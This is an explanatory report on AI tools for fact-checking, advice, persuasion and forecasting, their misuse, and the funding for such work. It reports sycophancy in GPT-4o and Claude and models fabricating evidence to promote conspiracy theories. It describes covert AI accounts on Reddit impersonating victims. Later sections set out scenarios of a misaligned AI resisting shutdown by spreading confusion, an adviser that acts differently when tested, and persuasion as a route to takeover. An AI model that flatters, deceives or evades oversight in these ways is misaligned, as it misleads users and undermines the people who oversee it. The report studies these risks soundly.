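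Grok named a source or gave a link in only 30% of its answers, so most users had to trust it without a source to check. That trust was least justified during breaking news. *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025) describes a study in which Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers about the conflict. False reports are most dangerous during a war, when a chatbot also has few settled facts to find.

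Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator reports that volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch on X than expected from earlier trends. Other causes can't be ruled out, because there was no similar platform without Grok for comparison. But if people are asking Grok instead of volunteering, there will be fewer people to check AI-written notes.

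### Personal advice and borrowed judgement

People ask chatbots what to do as well as what to believe. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of them. Health accounted for 27% of these, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and money for 11%. Ethics had its own category but was not among the top four, so it made up less than 11% of these and under 0.7% of all conversations. The study left out requests for general opinions, which would include many political questions. On X, politics was one of the main subjects people asked chatbots to check.

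Explicit questions about ethics may be rare because moral questions usually come up as part of something else. A user who asks whether to leave a partner is also asking who has behaved badly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found conversations in which Claude called someone "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side, and told the user what to do about the relationship.

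Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for three dangers: that a user would come to believe something false, let the AI make a moral judgement for them, or act against their own values. Letting the AI make the judgement is close to the opposite of moral reflection, because the user adopts a verdict without examining it. The most common severe danger was false belief, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships or lifestyle.

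Some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, and said afterwards things like "it wasn't me". In most cases, though, the researchers couldn't see what the person did next, so they could tell only that a conversation might distort someone's judgement.

Anthropic's measure of sycophancy includes milder failures, so its figures are much higher. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations in which users sought guidance, but the rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. It was 18% when users argued with Claude and 9% when they didn't. The company then trained newer models on invented conversations in which users push back. When tested on relationship conversations in which earlier models had given in, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The two models also differed in many other ways, and another copy of Claude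 graded the responses, so it isn't certain how much the new training helped.

These figures don't show whether Claude leaves people with better or worse judgement than they would otherwise have had. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people who ask it about a quarrel come away with an unfair view of the other person. Claude is helping if 150 of the 1,000 would have reached that view after talking to a friend, and doing harm if only 50 would have. The transcripts would be identical in both cases, and Anthropic says it cannot tell from them whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. Some users said they had turned to Claude because they couldn't afford a professional, so their alternative may have been no advice at all.

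People who choose to ask a chatbot also differ from those who don't. Someone who already feels persecuted may spend longer with a chatbot that agrees, which would make the chatbot look like the cause of beliefs it only confirmed. A company could test whether its chatbot causes such beliefs or only confirms them by giving a random half of its users a more candid model, then asking all users about their quarrels a month later.

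### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI compared two versions of a model on its users, but it gave too much weight to which one they preferred. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the updated model praising absurd business plans and applauding people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

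OpenAI explained that it had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it released the update.

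Cheng and colleagues found the same preference for flattery in their experiments, and here it appeared in a product with hundreds of millions of users. It also appeared outside OpenAI. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with Claude that might distort their judgement. Even a scoring model that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the more distorting reply a higher score.

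OpenAI caught the flattery within days because it was blatant. If the update had only made ChatGPT slightly too quick to agree with users about politics or ethics, they might have kept rating it highly for months.

### Leaders who consult AI

Some politicians already ask chatbots for advice, mostly informally. In August 2025, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. Earlier that year, New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The CIA has built something closer to Forethought's scenario planner. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that CIA analysts could question chatbots that imitate foreign leaders. The agency has not published a test of whether the chatbots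 predict what those leaders do.

Secrecy limits how useful such advice can be. Kristersson's office said he didn't share sensitive information with chatbots, which was sensible, but it meant their advice left out the facts that often matter most. Governments can instead run models on their own classified networks, but then outside researchers can't examine the advice, and a sycophantic model could go unnoticed for much longer than GPT-4o did.

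Procurement is slow as well. American agencies generally need cloud software to pass a security review that has often taken a year or more, and by then the approved model may be several versions out of date. Price is less of an obstacle for now, since in August 2025 OpenAI offered every federal agency its first year of ChatGPT for a dollar.

Using an AI adviser can hurt a leader politically even when its advice is good. "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," the AI researcher Virginia Dignum said after Kristersson's admission. Leaders who expect that reaction may hide their use of AI, which makes it harder to learn whether it helps.

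AI companies rely on their own systems more openly, though for narrower decisions. Anthropic had Claude grade the answers that shaped how later versions of Claude give advice, and X lets AI models decide which posts its writer should try to correct. Neither company was asking AI whether to train or release a more powerful model, the decision Dai and Goldhaber most want good advice to influence.

### Tools for mapping a dispute

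An official who can't check an AI adviser's conclusion might still be able to check its reasoning if a tool laid out the evidence clearly. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) paid fellows to build prototypes in 2025, then ran a competition for tools of this kind in 2026. It wanted AI methods that gather the sources on a difficult question, record which claims support or contradict each other, and help people judge what to believe. FLF believes existing tools mostly produce notes that suit one investigator and don't stand up to scrutiny from others.

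Entrants had to work on three very different cases. One was whether eggs are good for people, a vague question that needs breaking into smaller ones. Another was whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. Physicists consider the question settled, but an outsider would struggle to see why.

The third case was the origin of COVID-19, which two people debated for 15 hours in early 2024 with $100,000 at stake. Both judges decided that the virus had spread naturally from animals, but six estimates of the odds based on the same evidence differed by up to 23 orders of magnitude.

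Such huge gaps can come from modest disagreements. If two analysts differ by a factor of ten, always in the same direction, on how strongly each of 23 independent pieces of evidence favours a laboratory leak, their final odds will differ by a factor of 10²³. A seventh estimate of the total would hardly help. A tool that compared the analysts' numbers for each piece of evidence could show people where the largest disagreements were, so they could investigate those.

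FLF announced more than $200,000 in awards in October 2026. It had asked the judges whether an entry would help someone reason better about the case, whether it would work on other questions, and whether other people could build on it. Their answers are expert opinions. Researchers could measure the benefit by giving one group a winning tool and another an ordinary search engine, then testing both groups on disputes that have since been resolved. FLF hopes to use the tools to guide its own strategy, and says good ones could influence how it spends millions of dollars a year.

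## Misuse: how the same abilities can deceive and entrench

Many of the proposed tools are dual-use, meaning that the same ability can do good or harm. A tool that shows exactly where two camps disagree about the origin of COVID-19 could help them settle the question, but it could also show a propagandist which doubts to exploit. An AI needs information about which arguments change people's minds whether it is used to correct false beliefs or spread them.

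*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs. AI could manipulate people, it could do so much of their thinking that their own skills decline, and feedback loops between people and AI systems could narrow the range of ideas both draw on. These problems probably make one another worse, since someone who has stopped checking arguments is easier to mislead. The researchers also think AI could improve reasoning to an unprecedented degree, but that this won't happen by default.

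### What makes an AI persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that AI persuades much more by supplying a lot of information than by exploiting what it knows about each person, which is what many people fear. In three experiments covering 707 political issues, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved opinions by roughly 9 points on a 100-point scale. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained.

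Telling the model about the person added only 0.4 points, and training it with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6. Telling it to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive.

The researchers also trained a scoring model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The score doesn't measure whether a reply is true, so the same method could improve a fact-checker or a propaganda bot. Safeguards on the largest commercial models can't prevent such misuse, because anyone can download a small open model and modify it.

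Greater persuasiveness usually came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o focused on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

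The false claims may have been a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, too small a change to show whether lying helps.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

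| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, which cut its replies from nearly 300 words to about 55 and its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12.

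The AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more, and those who had talked to canvassers gave 7 pence more. These sums are so small that the result may not generalize to larger donations.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

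### Whether truth has an advantage

If true arguments persuade better than false ones, more persuasive AI should make people's beliefs more accurate, even when liars have it too. If true arguments have no such advantage, the result depends on who uses the AI most. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI that argued either for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false.

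| AI model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In every row except the third, the researchers allowed the models to invent evidence, and truth had no consistent advantage. People rated GPT-4o's arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

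In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and people's sense that their conversation partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. Hardly anyone can check 37 claims during a fast conversation.

Other results suggest that truth has an advantage. About 16% of people who heard GPT-4o without safeguards argue against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard it argue in favour. Belief also fell below its starting level after the researchers revealed the deception and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. The participant who had reached 99% ended at 10%. But a real deceiver wouldn't confess, and the victim might never hear a rebuttal.

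People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, arguments against a theory cut the share who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while arguments in favour raised that share by at most about 9 points, even with the most effective model. These were mock posts, so nobody risked their reputation, but the result suggests that false beliefs from AI might spread less readily than corrections.

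The strongest evidence that developers can give truth an advantage comes from how the models behave. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, without significantly weakening its arguments against them. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

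If all chatbots had the effects in the table's third row, misleading conversations would have to outnumber truthful ones by about 2.4 to one before beliefs became less accurate on average. With standard GPT-4o, equal numbers of each would roughly cancel out. The advantage of truthful conversations therefore depends on developers choosing to build it in, and people who want to deceive can choose a model without it.

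A speaker can mislead people by carefully selecting accurate claims, a practice called paltering. GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points when it was supposed to be accurate, partly by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A claim checker that checked each sentence separately might find no errors.

### Use outside the laboratory

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a covert experiment on Reddit that did both. Researchers from Zurich ran anonymous GPT-4o accounts on a forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts outperformed about 98% of users, and some pretended to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor.

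Hackenburg and colleagues write that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI for two-way conversations with the public. Knowing exactly what campaigns spend on AI wouldn't tell us its effect, because an ad costs the same whether it changes ten thousand votes or none.

A chatbot can answer objections, unlike an AI-written ad. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with a model was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

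Conversations are harder to deliver to voters, because most people won't spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot. If 1% of voters did, and each moved by 12.9 points, average opinion would shift by 0.13 points. Months later, only about 0.02 points of that shift would remain. An effect this small could matter in an extremely close election, but it wouldn't transform politics.

Linch therefore estimates that AI's overall real-world persuasive ability is between that of an ordinary person and that of a typical professional, well below what the experiments suggest. One of his reasons is that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI no faster than other office-based industries, whereas software companies, where AI matches professionals at many tasks, have adopted it very quickly.

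Companies that run popular chatbots already have hundreds of millions of people talking to their systems every week, so a slight slant in the answers could reach far more people than a campaign could.

### Trusted tools that are hard to displace

Trust lock-in would make such a slant last. Suppose that each year 10% of a mediocre fact-checker's users consider switching to a better one. If everyone who considered switching did so, the fact-checker would lose half its users in under seven years. If they first asked it for advice, and it persuaded nine in ten of them to stay, that would take 69 years.

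Forethought warns that someone with an agenda could also build a supposedly neutral tool to manipulate its users. For now, building a good tool for tracking misinformation takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. As AI takes over the development work, computing power, which propagandists can also buy, will matter more.

Forethought points out that some tool will have the advantage of coming first. If everyone who worried about lock-in held back, that advantage would go to someone less careful. This is a reason to get good tools into use early, even though a flawed early tool might be the one that lasts.

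Forethought's main safeguard is to make tools open to inspection, so that people can settle disputes about which ones to trust. For example, X publishes the code and volunteers' ratings for Community Notes, so outside researchers could find accurate notes that the system's threshold was keeping hidden. Nobody can examine Grok's fact-checks as thoroughly.

Independent ratings are another safeguard. MacAskill proposes judging AI models by their effect on users, which could catch a model that misleads people with true statements, where a test of individual statements would not. Forethought points out that testing a tool could cost less than building one. The evaluators would need income that doesn't come from the companies they rate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the sellers of mortgage securities paid the credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many bad securities.

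People could also consult several rival verifiers. If each of three systems misses 10% of false claims, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% will get past all three. If all three run on one company's model and miss the same claims, 10% will. Hallgren (2026) warns in *Open Problems in AI-Mediated Epistemic Resilience* that systems which look diverse can be secretly coupled in this way. A useful audit would therefore check whether rivals share models, training data or search engines, as well as whether they agree.

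None of this helps people who don't want to be corrected. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a piece of speculative fiction, describes groups whose AI systems help them defend false beliefs indefinitely. Each group could have its own trusted adviser and ratings agency, and a reason to distrust everyone else's. Finnveden's idea of asking opponents to agree on a method before they know its answers is more promising here, but they have to agree before they stop listening to each other.

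### An elite with better tools

Better judgement can bring money and power, which can be used to improve judgement further. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and the one with better forecasting tools earns 10% a year while the other earns 5%. After twenty years, the first group is 2.5 times as rich, and the gap will keep growing if that group spends some of its extra wealth on better tools. Forethought calls this epistemic power concentration. The group can gain this advantage without deceiving anyone, but it may come to prefer that everyone else stay confused.

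AI companies could be the first such group, since they can use their newest systems before anyone else. Bengio and Stix (2025) argue in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* that private AI development inside companies is a serious threat to society. Outsiders can't judge how far behind they are if they don't know what the companies have built. Governments could create a similar gap by keeping the best AI advisers on classified networks, out of reach of the courts, legislators and journalists who are supposed to hold those governments to account.

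Wide access is the obvious safeguard. A small charity with an excellent AI persuader could compete with a rich lobbying firm, and an opposition party with a good forecaster could challenge a minister's plans. The case for sharing is strong for tools that mainly inform their own users, such as forecasters and claim checkers, but weaker for systems trained to change other people's minds, because any new user could also use them to manipulate people.

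Equal access would still leave the suppliers with power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could favor one side of a contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for. If both sides in a referendum used the same company's AI, and it argued slightly better for one of them, the two sides might not notice. Auditors could check by having the model argue each side to a random sample of people and comparing the results. But a difference might be justified, as with GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories.

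### Threats and permanent promises

The tools that could help governments keep an agreement to slow AI development could also make threats believable. Suppose one country can launch a cyberattack that would cost its neighbour 100 and itself 20, and it demands a payment of 30. The neighbour can refuse, because the attacker would lose 20 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat. But if the attacker first hands the decision to an AI system that will attack unless the neighbour pays, and that nobody can stop, refusing would cost the neighbour 100, so it is better off paying the 30.

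The neighbour could protect itself by using a similar system to rule out ever paying. Each government would then want to commit first. If both committed at the same moment, the attack would go ahead, although neither side wanted it. Forethought worries about this kind of race.

One safeguard would be to build enforcement systems that accept only commitments every affected party has agreed to. This would allow treaties and rule out blackmail. It would also rule out some useful threats, such as a promise to defend an ally against invasion, so governments would probably resist it. A narrower rule could ban automatic punishment for refusing to pay, but extortionists would describe their demands as something else.

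Premature choices are dangerous even when everyone agrees to them. Governments might sign a treaty in 2030 that divides up the resources of space and classes digital minds as property, then have AI systems enforce it forever. If people later realised that digital minds could suffer, they could no longer change the rules. More reliable enforcement would make such a mistake harder to correct.

An expiry date would let people correct such mistakes, though it would weaken some agreements that need to last. If a pause in AI development ended automatically after five years, each side might spend the fifth year preparing to race. The parties could instead let the pause continue until a large majority voted to end it. Permanent property rights deserve much more suspicion than such a pause, because a pause leaves most options open.

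### Strategic skill in a misaligned AI

Dai's hope that strategically competent AI will advise people to stop before a dangerous intelligence explosion depends on the AI being aligned. Suppose strategic skill would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if the system were aligned and raise it by 40 points if it weren't. Developing the skill would then reduce risk only if the system had more than an 80% chance of being aligned.

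A misaligned system with this skill could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other, so it might not need to overpower anyone. Paul Christiano described this possibility in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). In his scenario, if a government then tried to shut the system down, the system could spread confusion about what was happening. People in the street might not know whether they were seeing an AI resisting control or a government abusing its power.

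In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) considers persuasion far beyond the human range a key ability in many of the most likely early routes to AI takeover. Such persuasion could work by changing what people expect of one another. For example, each general might join a coup if an AI convinced them that all the others supported it. Finnveden hoped that shared knowledge of the danger would help countries cooperate, and a lie could coordinate the generals in the same way. Linch adds that persuasive AI could entrench preferences that people would have rejected after better reflection, which would reduce flourishing even if humanity survived.

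Rival advisers offer some protection, since a misaligned system would have to deceive them too or get them to cooperate. Officials could also limit how much an adviser writes. Short, slow replies removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters in the debating experiment, and such replies would give officials time to check each claim. Costello and colleagues found that replies half as long corrected conspiracy beliefs at least as well, so a limit needn't make honest advice much less convincing. Governments could guard against the confusion Christiano describes by agreeing in advance who may order a shutdown and how the public can confirm the order is genuine.

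Audits are least reliable against a scheming AI adviser. Christiano warned that AI systems can recognise when people are testing them and adjust their behaviour. A biased fact-checker will probably make mistakes that an auditor can find, but a scheming adviser could give excellent advice for years and mislead its users only when they asked whether to build its successor.

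## Is this work worth speeding up ahead of other uses of AI?

Building an AI fact-checker or forecaster takes money, computing power and talent that could go to something else, such as research on keeping AI under control. Differential acceleration means speeding up risk-reducing uses of AI relative to risk-creating ones. It is one form of differential technology development, which 80,000 Hours describes as influencing the order in which technologies emerge so that the world is safer.

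Whether a tool is worth speeding up depends on whether it would help, whether it would arrive in time anyway, and whether building it would also speed up dangerous AI. Funding an excellent AI forecaster is a poor use of a donor's money if a bank would have paid for the same system a month later. A tool that nobody else would build could still do harm if the methods behind it made AI agents better at pursuing their own goals.

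### Getting the defence before the danger

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make the main case in Forethought's March 2025 article on tools for existential security. They find it hard to imagine anyone speeding up an important application by decades, because companies sooner or later build what people will pay for. Extra effort might speed up the most obviously profitable tools by only weeks or a few months, and tools with fewer buyers by many months or even years. But they think a few months could be enough if a defence arrives before the danger it addresses.

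Suppose an AI system for inspecting data centres is equally likely to be ready at any time from 12 months before governments need it to 24 months after. Finishing it three months sooner helps only if it would otherwise have been up to three months late, which has a 3 in 36 chance, or about 8%. If having the system in time cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, the speed-up cuts it by about 0.4 points on average. If the possible dates were spread over ten years instead of three, the speed-up would cut it by about 0.1 points. Rapid progress narrows the range of possible dates, so each month of speed-up reduces the risk more.

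If the same project also brought the danger forward by one month, it would lose a third of its benefit. If it brought the danger forward by three months, the order would be the same as without the project, and everyone would have three months less to prepare.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives two reasons for speeding up good tools instead of slowing down risky ones. The first is that almost everyone welcomes a useful tool, while people who want a technology oppose attempts to delay it. The second is that a small team can start work on a tool, but delaying a technology requires agreement from nearly everyone who could build it, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* found.

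But when each group can decide alone whether to build a tool, a harmful one is more likely to get built. If ten groups consider building a harmful tool, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one builds it is about 65%. 80,000 Hours advises people to seek help in judging whether a particular tool favours harmful uses, which would catch some of these mistakes.

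### How to bring a tool forward

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe several ways to speed up the development of an AI tool, such as preparing the data it will learn from. A developer who wants an adviser that catches bad decisions could collect examples of known errors, and someone who wants to automate a field of research could save the working notes and conversations that researchers seldom publish. Good performance tests are also useful because they give developers a target and sometimes let a system practise without human help. For a negotiation tool, a prize for the best test might achieve more than another year gathering transcripts.

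Developers can also improve scaffolding, the software around a model that breaks up its task and gives it tools. In an AI forecaster, for example, scaffolding takes the model through the research steps. The next model may make this software unnecessary, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it can still be worth building if the temporary improvement comes at a critical time or helps people produce better data for later systems.

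Computing power will matter more as AI takes over research and development, because whoever allocates it will decide which tools improve fastest. The practical work now is to persuade AI companies and governments to reserve some computing power for protective uses. The remaining obstacles mostly concern adoption. An official may refuse a tool because it is awkward to use, comes from an unknown maker, or would expose confidential files. A team can work on all of these problems before the underlying models are good enough.

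According to Forethought's April 2026 essay, weak models were the main obstacle in 2024, but by 2026 existing models could have supported several useful tools that nobody had built. The essay predicts that a lack of computing power, trust and ground truth will become the main obstacle as AI does more of the building. That favours starting now on work that takes human time, such as collecting a year of recorded discussions between researchers, rather than on interfaces, which an AI system may soon be able to write well in an afternoon.

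Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested in 2025 that perhaps 30% of people in the existential risk field, which works to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters, should already be focusing on such applications, and that the share could later pass half. Besides AI for epistemics, their figure includes coordination tools and tools aimed at single dangers, such as systems that detect new pandemics. One reader of their article preferred about 5%. In a field of 2,000 people, 30% would be 600 people and 5% would be 100. 80,000 Hours' "few hundred" falls between the two.

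They also argue that newcomers get in one another's way less in this work than in politics, where many people compete for the attention of a few officials. Two teams can build different tools side by side. This is a good reason to expect the hundredth person to join to be useful, but the argument is weaker for getting the tools adopted, because the teams would then be competing for the same officials.

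### Whether an early lead lasts

In Forethought's August 2024 essay, Finnveden argues that AI's effect on people's reasoning may be path-dependent, meaning that where it ends up depends on how it started. People often choose the truth when the choice is clear, but those who reason badly can't tell which methods lead to it, so they may keep choosing bad methods. People who already reason well are better able to recognize good methods and keep using them.

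Finnveden also thinks that people today reason worse than their technology allows because political and selfish motives distort their beliefs, and that better technology won't remove those motives by itself. He can imagine AI companies continuously working on forecasting and strategic analysis and sharing the results, but he can equally imagine them using AI almost entirely for technical research. He says his ability to imagine both may only reflect his ignorance, and he considers the case for path dependence less solid than the case that good reasoning matters.

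Self-reinforcement alone doesn't make an early lead permanent. Suppose that each year, 90% of people with a reliable AI adviser choose a reliable one again, while 20% of people with an unreliable adviser switch to a reliable one. If one country starts with 80% of its people using reliable advisers and another with 20%, the gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to about 10 after five years, and both countries approach 67%. For the lead to last, switching would have to become harder as more people came to rely on the same adviser, as in trust lock-in. But even a temporary lead could be very valuable if governments made their most important decisions about AI during those five years.

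The internet, which one of Douglas's commenters compared with AI, is a discouraging precedent. Another commenter, who went online in the early 1990s, remembered a surprisingly cooperative place where reputations mattered. In this account, the internet got worse when companies such as Facebook began measuring how long people stayed and found that anger kept them there. If so, the internet started well, but commercial pressure undid that.

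Chatbot developers face the same pressure, as OpenAI found when it trained GPT-4o on users' ratings. Forethought therefore wants organisations that don't depend on engagement, profit or political influence to build these tools. Such organisations are often short of money, so Forethought suggests that they test richer companies' tools and publish the results. Community Notes is a partial counterexample, because a commercial social network runs it and still publishes the code.

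### Better models and commercial rivals

More general methods that use more computing power have made many clever AI systems obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Researchers call this pattern the "bitter lesson" because the obsolete systems often contained years of human expertise. The step-by-step instructions in today's AI forecasters could also become obsolete, since Finnveden expects later systems to move between kinds of evidence in no fixed order.

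Bot design still mattered in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, where the ten best bots did far better than the field as a whole. But the result doesn't show how long a good design keeps its advantage once a new model comes out.

In response, Finnveden suggests choosing work that benefits from more computing power and that companies have little reason to do. Software that writes forecasting questions and later looks up the answers is a good example, because more computing power would produce more questions to learn from. Making AI agents better at using websites would be a poor choice, since every large AI company is already working on that.

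Experiments on how people respond to AI advice are especially hard to postpone. Researchers could at any time train an AI only on old documents and test it on what happened next, but they can't remove people's knowledge of those events. To learn whether AI advice improves people's forecasts of events two years away, researchers have to start at least two years before they need the result.

Work can be useful even if it later becomes obsolete. The people who did it will have learned how to improve the next model, and an early demonstration may persuade a government or an AI company to invest. An organisation that starts early also has more time to build a record that others can check.

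Companies may build the tools anyway. The reader who preferred 5% pointed out that politicians and business leaders would want better predictions, and that firms would pay for help with mergers. The reader wanted the field to concentrate on automating AI safety research, which fewer companies would fund. One of the article's writers replied that whoever was winning the AI race would have an obvious interest in safety research too. A market for a tool shows that someone will build it eventually, but the case for speeding it up depends on how soon that would happen.

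80,000 Hours uses COVID vaccines to show how long a useful technology can take to reach people. Scientists had proved the underlying mRNA technology by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. The example also suggests that demand can matter more than time, since development went quickly once governments badly wanted the vaccines. But a tool meant to prevent a disaster has to be ready before the disaster creates that demand.

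Some improvements may never be profitable. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* predicts that AI companies will fix glaring errors, such as invented court cases, because customers notice them, but that subtler biases will survive because they don't hurt sales. Mild flattery may even please users. Traders will pay for price forecasts, but hardly anyone pays for forecasts of rare disasters or for help with ethics.

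A donor who funds something profitable may just displace an investor. If investors would otherwise have funded a similar forecasting company, they may put their money elsewhere, and within a year or two the technology will be no further along than it would have been without the donation. Forethought accepts that this will often happen, and suggests choosing neglected tools or speeding up a tool when having it even slightly sooner would matter.

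### What happened to the funding

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, planned to spend about $8–10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. It expected to give most projects it funded between $100,000 and $1 million over six months to two years. It was particularly interested in decisions about global catastrophes. It was more confident about forecasting than about reasoning tools such as argument analysers, and expected to fund more forecasting projects.

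Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the proposed projects than planned. The fund closed on 30 March. Coefficient Giving did not give a reason in either notice, and it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI, so the closure is weak evidence that it lost confidence in the work. One observer thought the change might improve the grants, since they would presumably have to meet the same standards as other AI spending.

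Some donors had clearly lost patience with forecasting. Abramovitch (2026), in *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, welcomed the closure, despite having been the top-ranked forecaster for about a year on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Abramovitch estimated that effective altruists, who try to give where their money does the most good, had put nearly $100 million into forecasting, and said they could not name a decision it had clearly improved. Through other grants, the same donors could point to hens freed from cages and children saved from malaria. Abramovitch also argued that if forecasts were useful, donors would mostly be paying teams to answer important questions, but they had paid for platforms and software.

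The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American national security officials, but most of the details were confidential. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks, whose influence is also diffuse. He expected AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, and conceded that forecasting research had had far less impact than he had hoped.

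Other readers objected that influencing a decision isn't the same as improving it. One suspected that the institute might have made AI companies' policies worse, because superforecasters tend to think the risk of extinction is low. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%. Nobody knows yet whether that was too low, but superforecasters have a record of underestimating AI progress, so the worry is reasonable.

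Abramovitch's evidence mostly concerns human forecasters. AI removes the delay and much of the expense that made them hard to use, so it could succeed where they failed. But if officials ignored human forecasts because the forecasts wouldn't have changed their decisions, faster and cheaper ones won't help much.

Forecasting can draw on commercial as well as charitable money. Forethought thinks investors probably already want to fund AI forecasters, and companies such as FutureSearch and Preseen sell forecasts. Work on flourishing, including tools for moral reflection, has fewer commercial backers and may get little charitable money either. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of many donors, is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund that will support forecasting alongside its main work on AI safety and governance. EA Funds expects only a small minority of the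 new fund's grants to go to flourishing futures and digital sentience.

### Whether there is time left

A tool that takes two years to build won't affect a decision people make next summer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down a great deal. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

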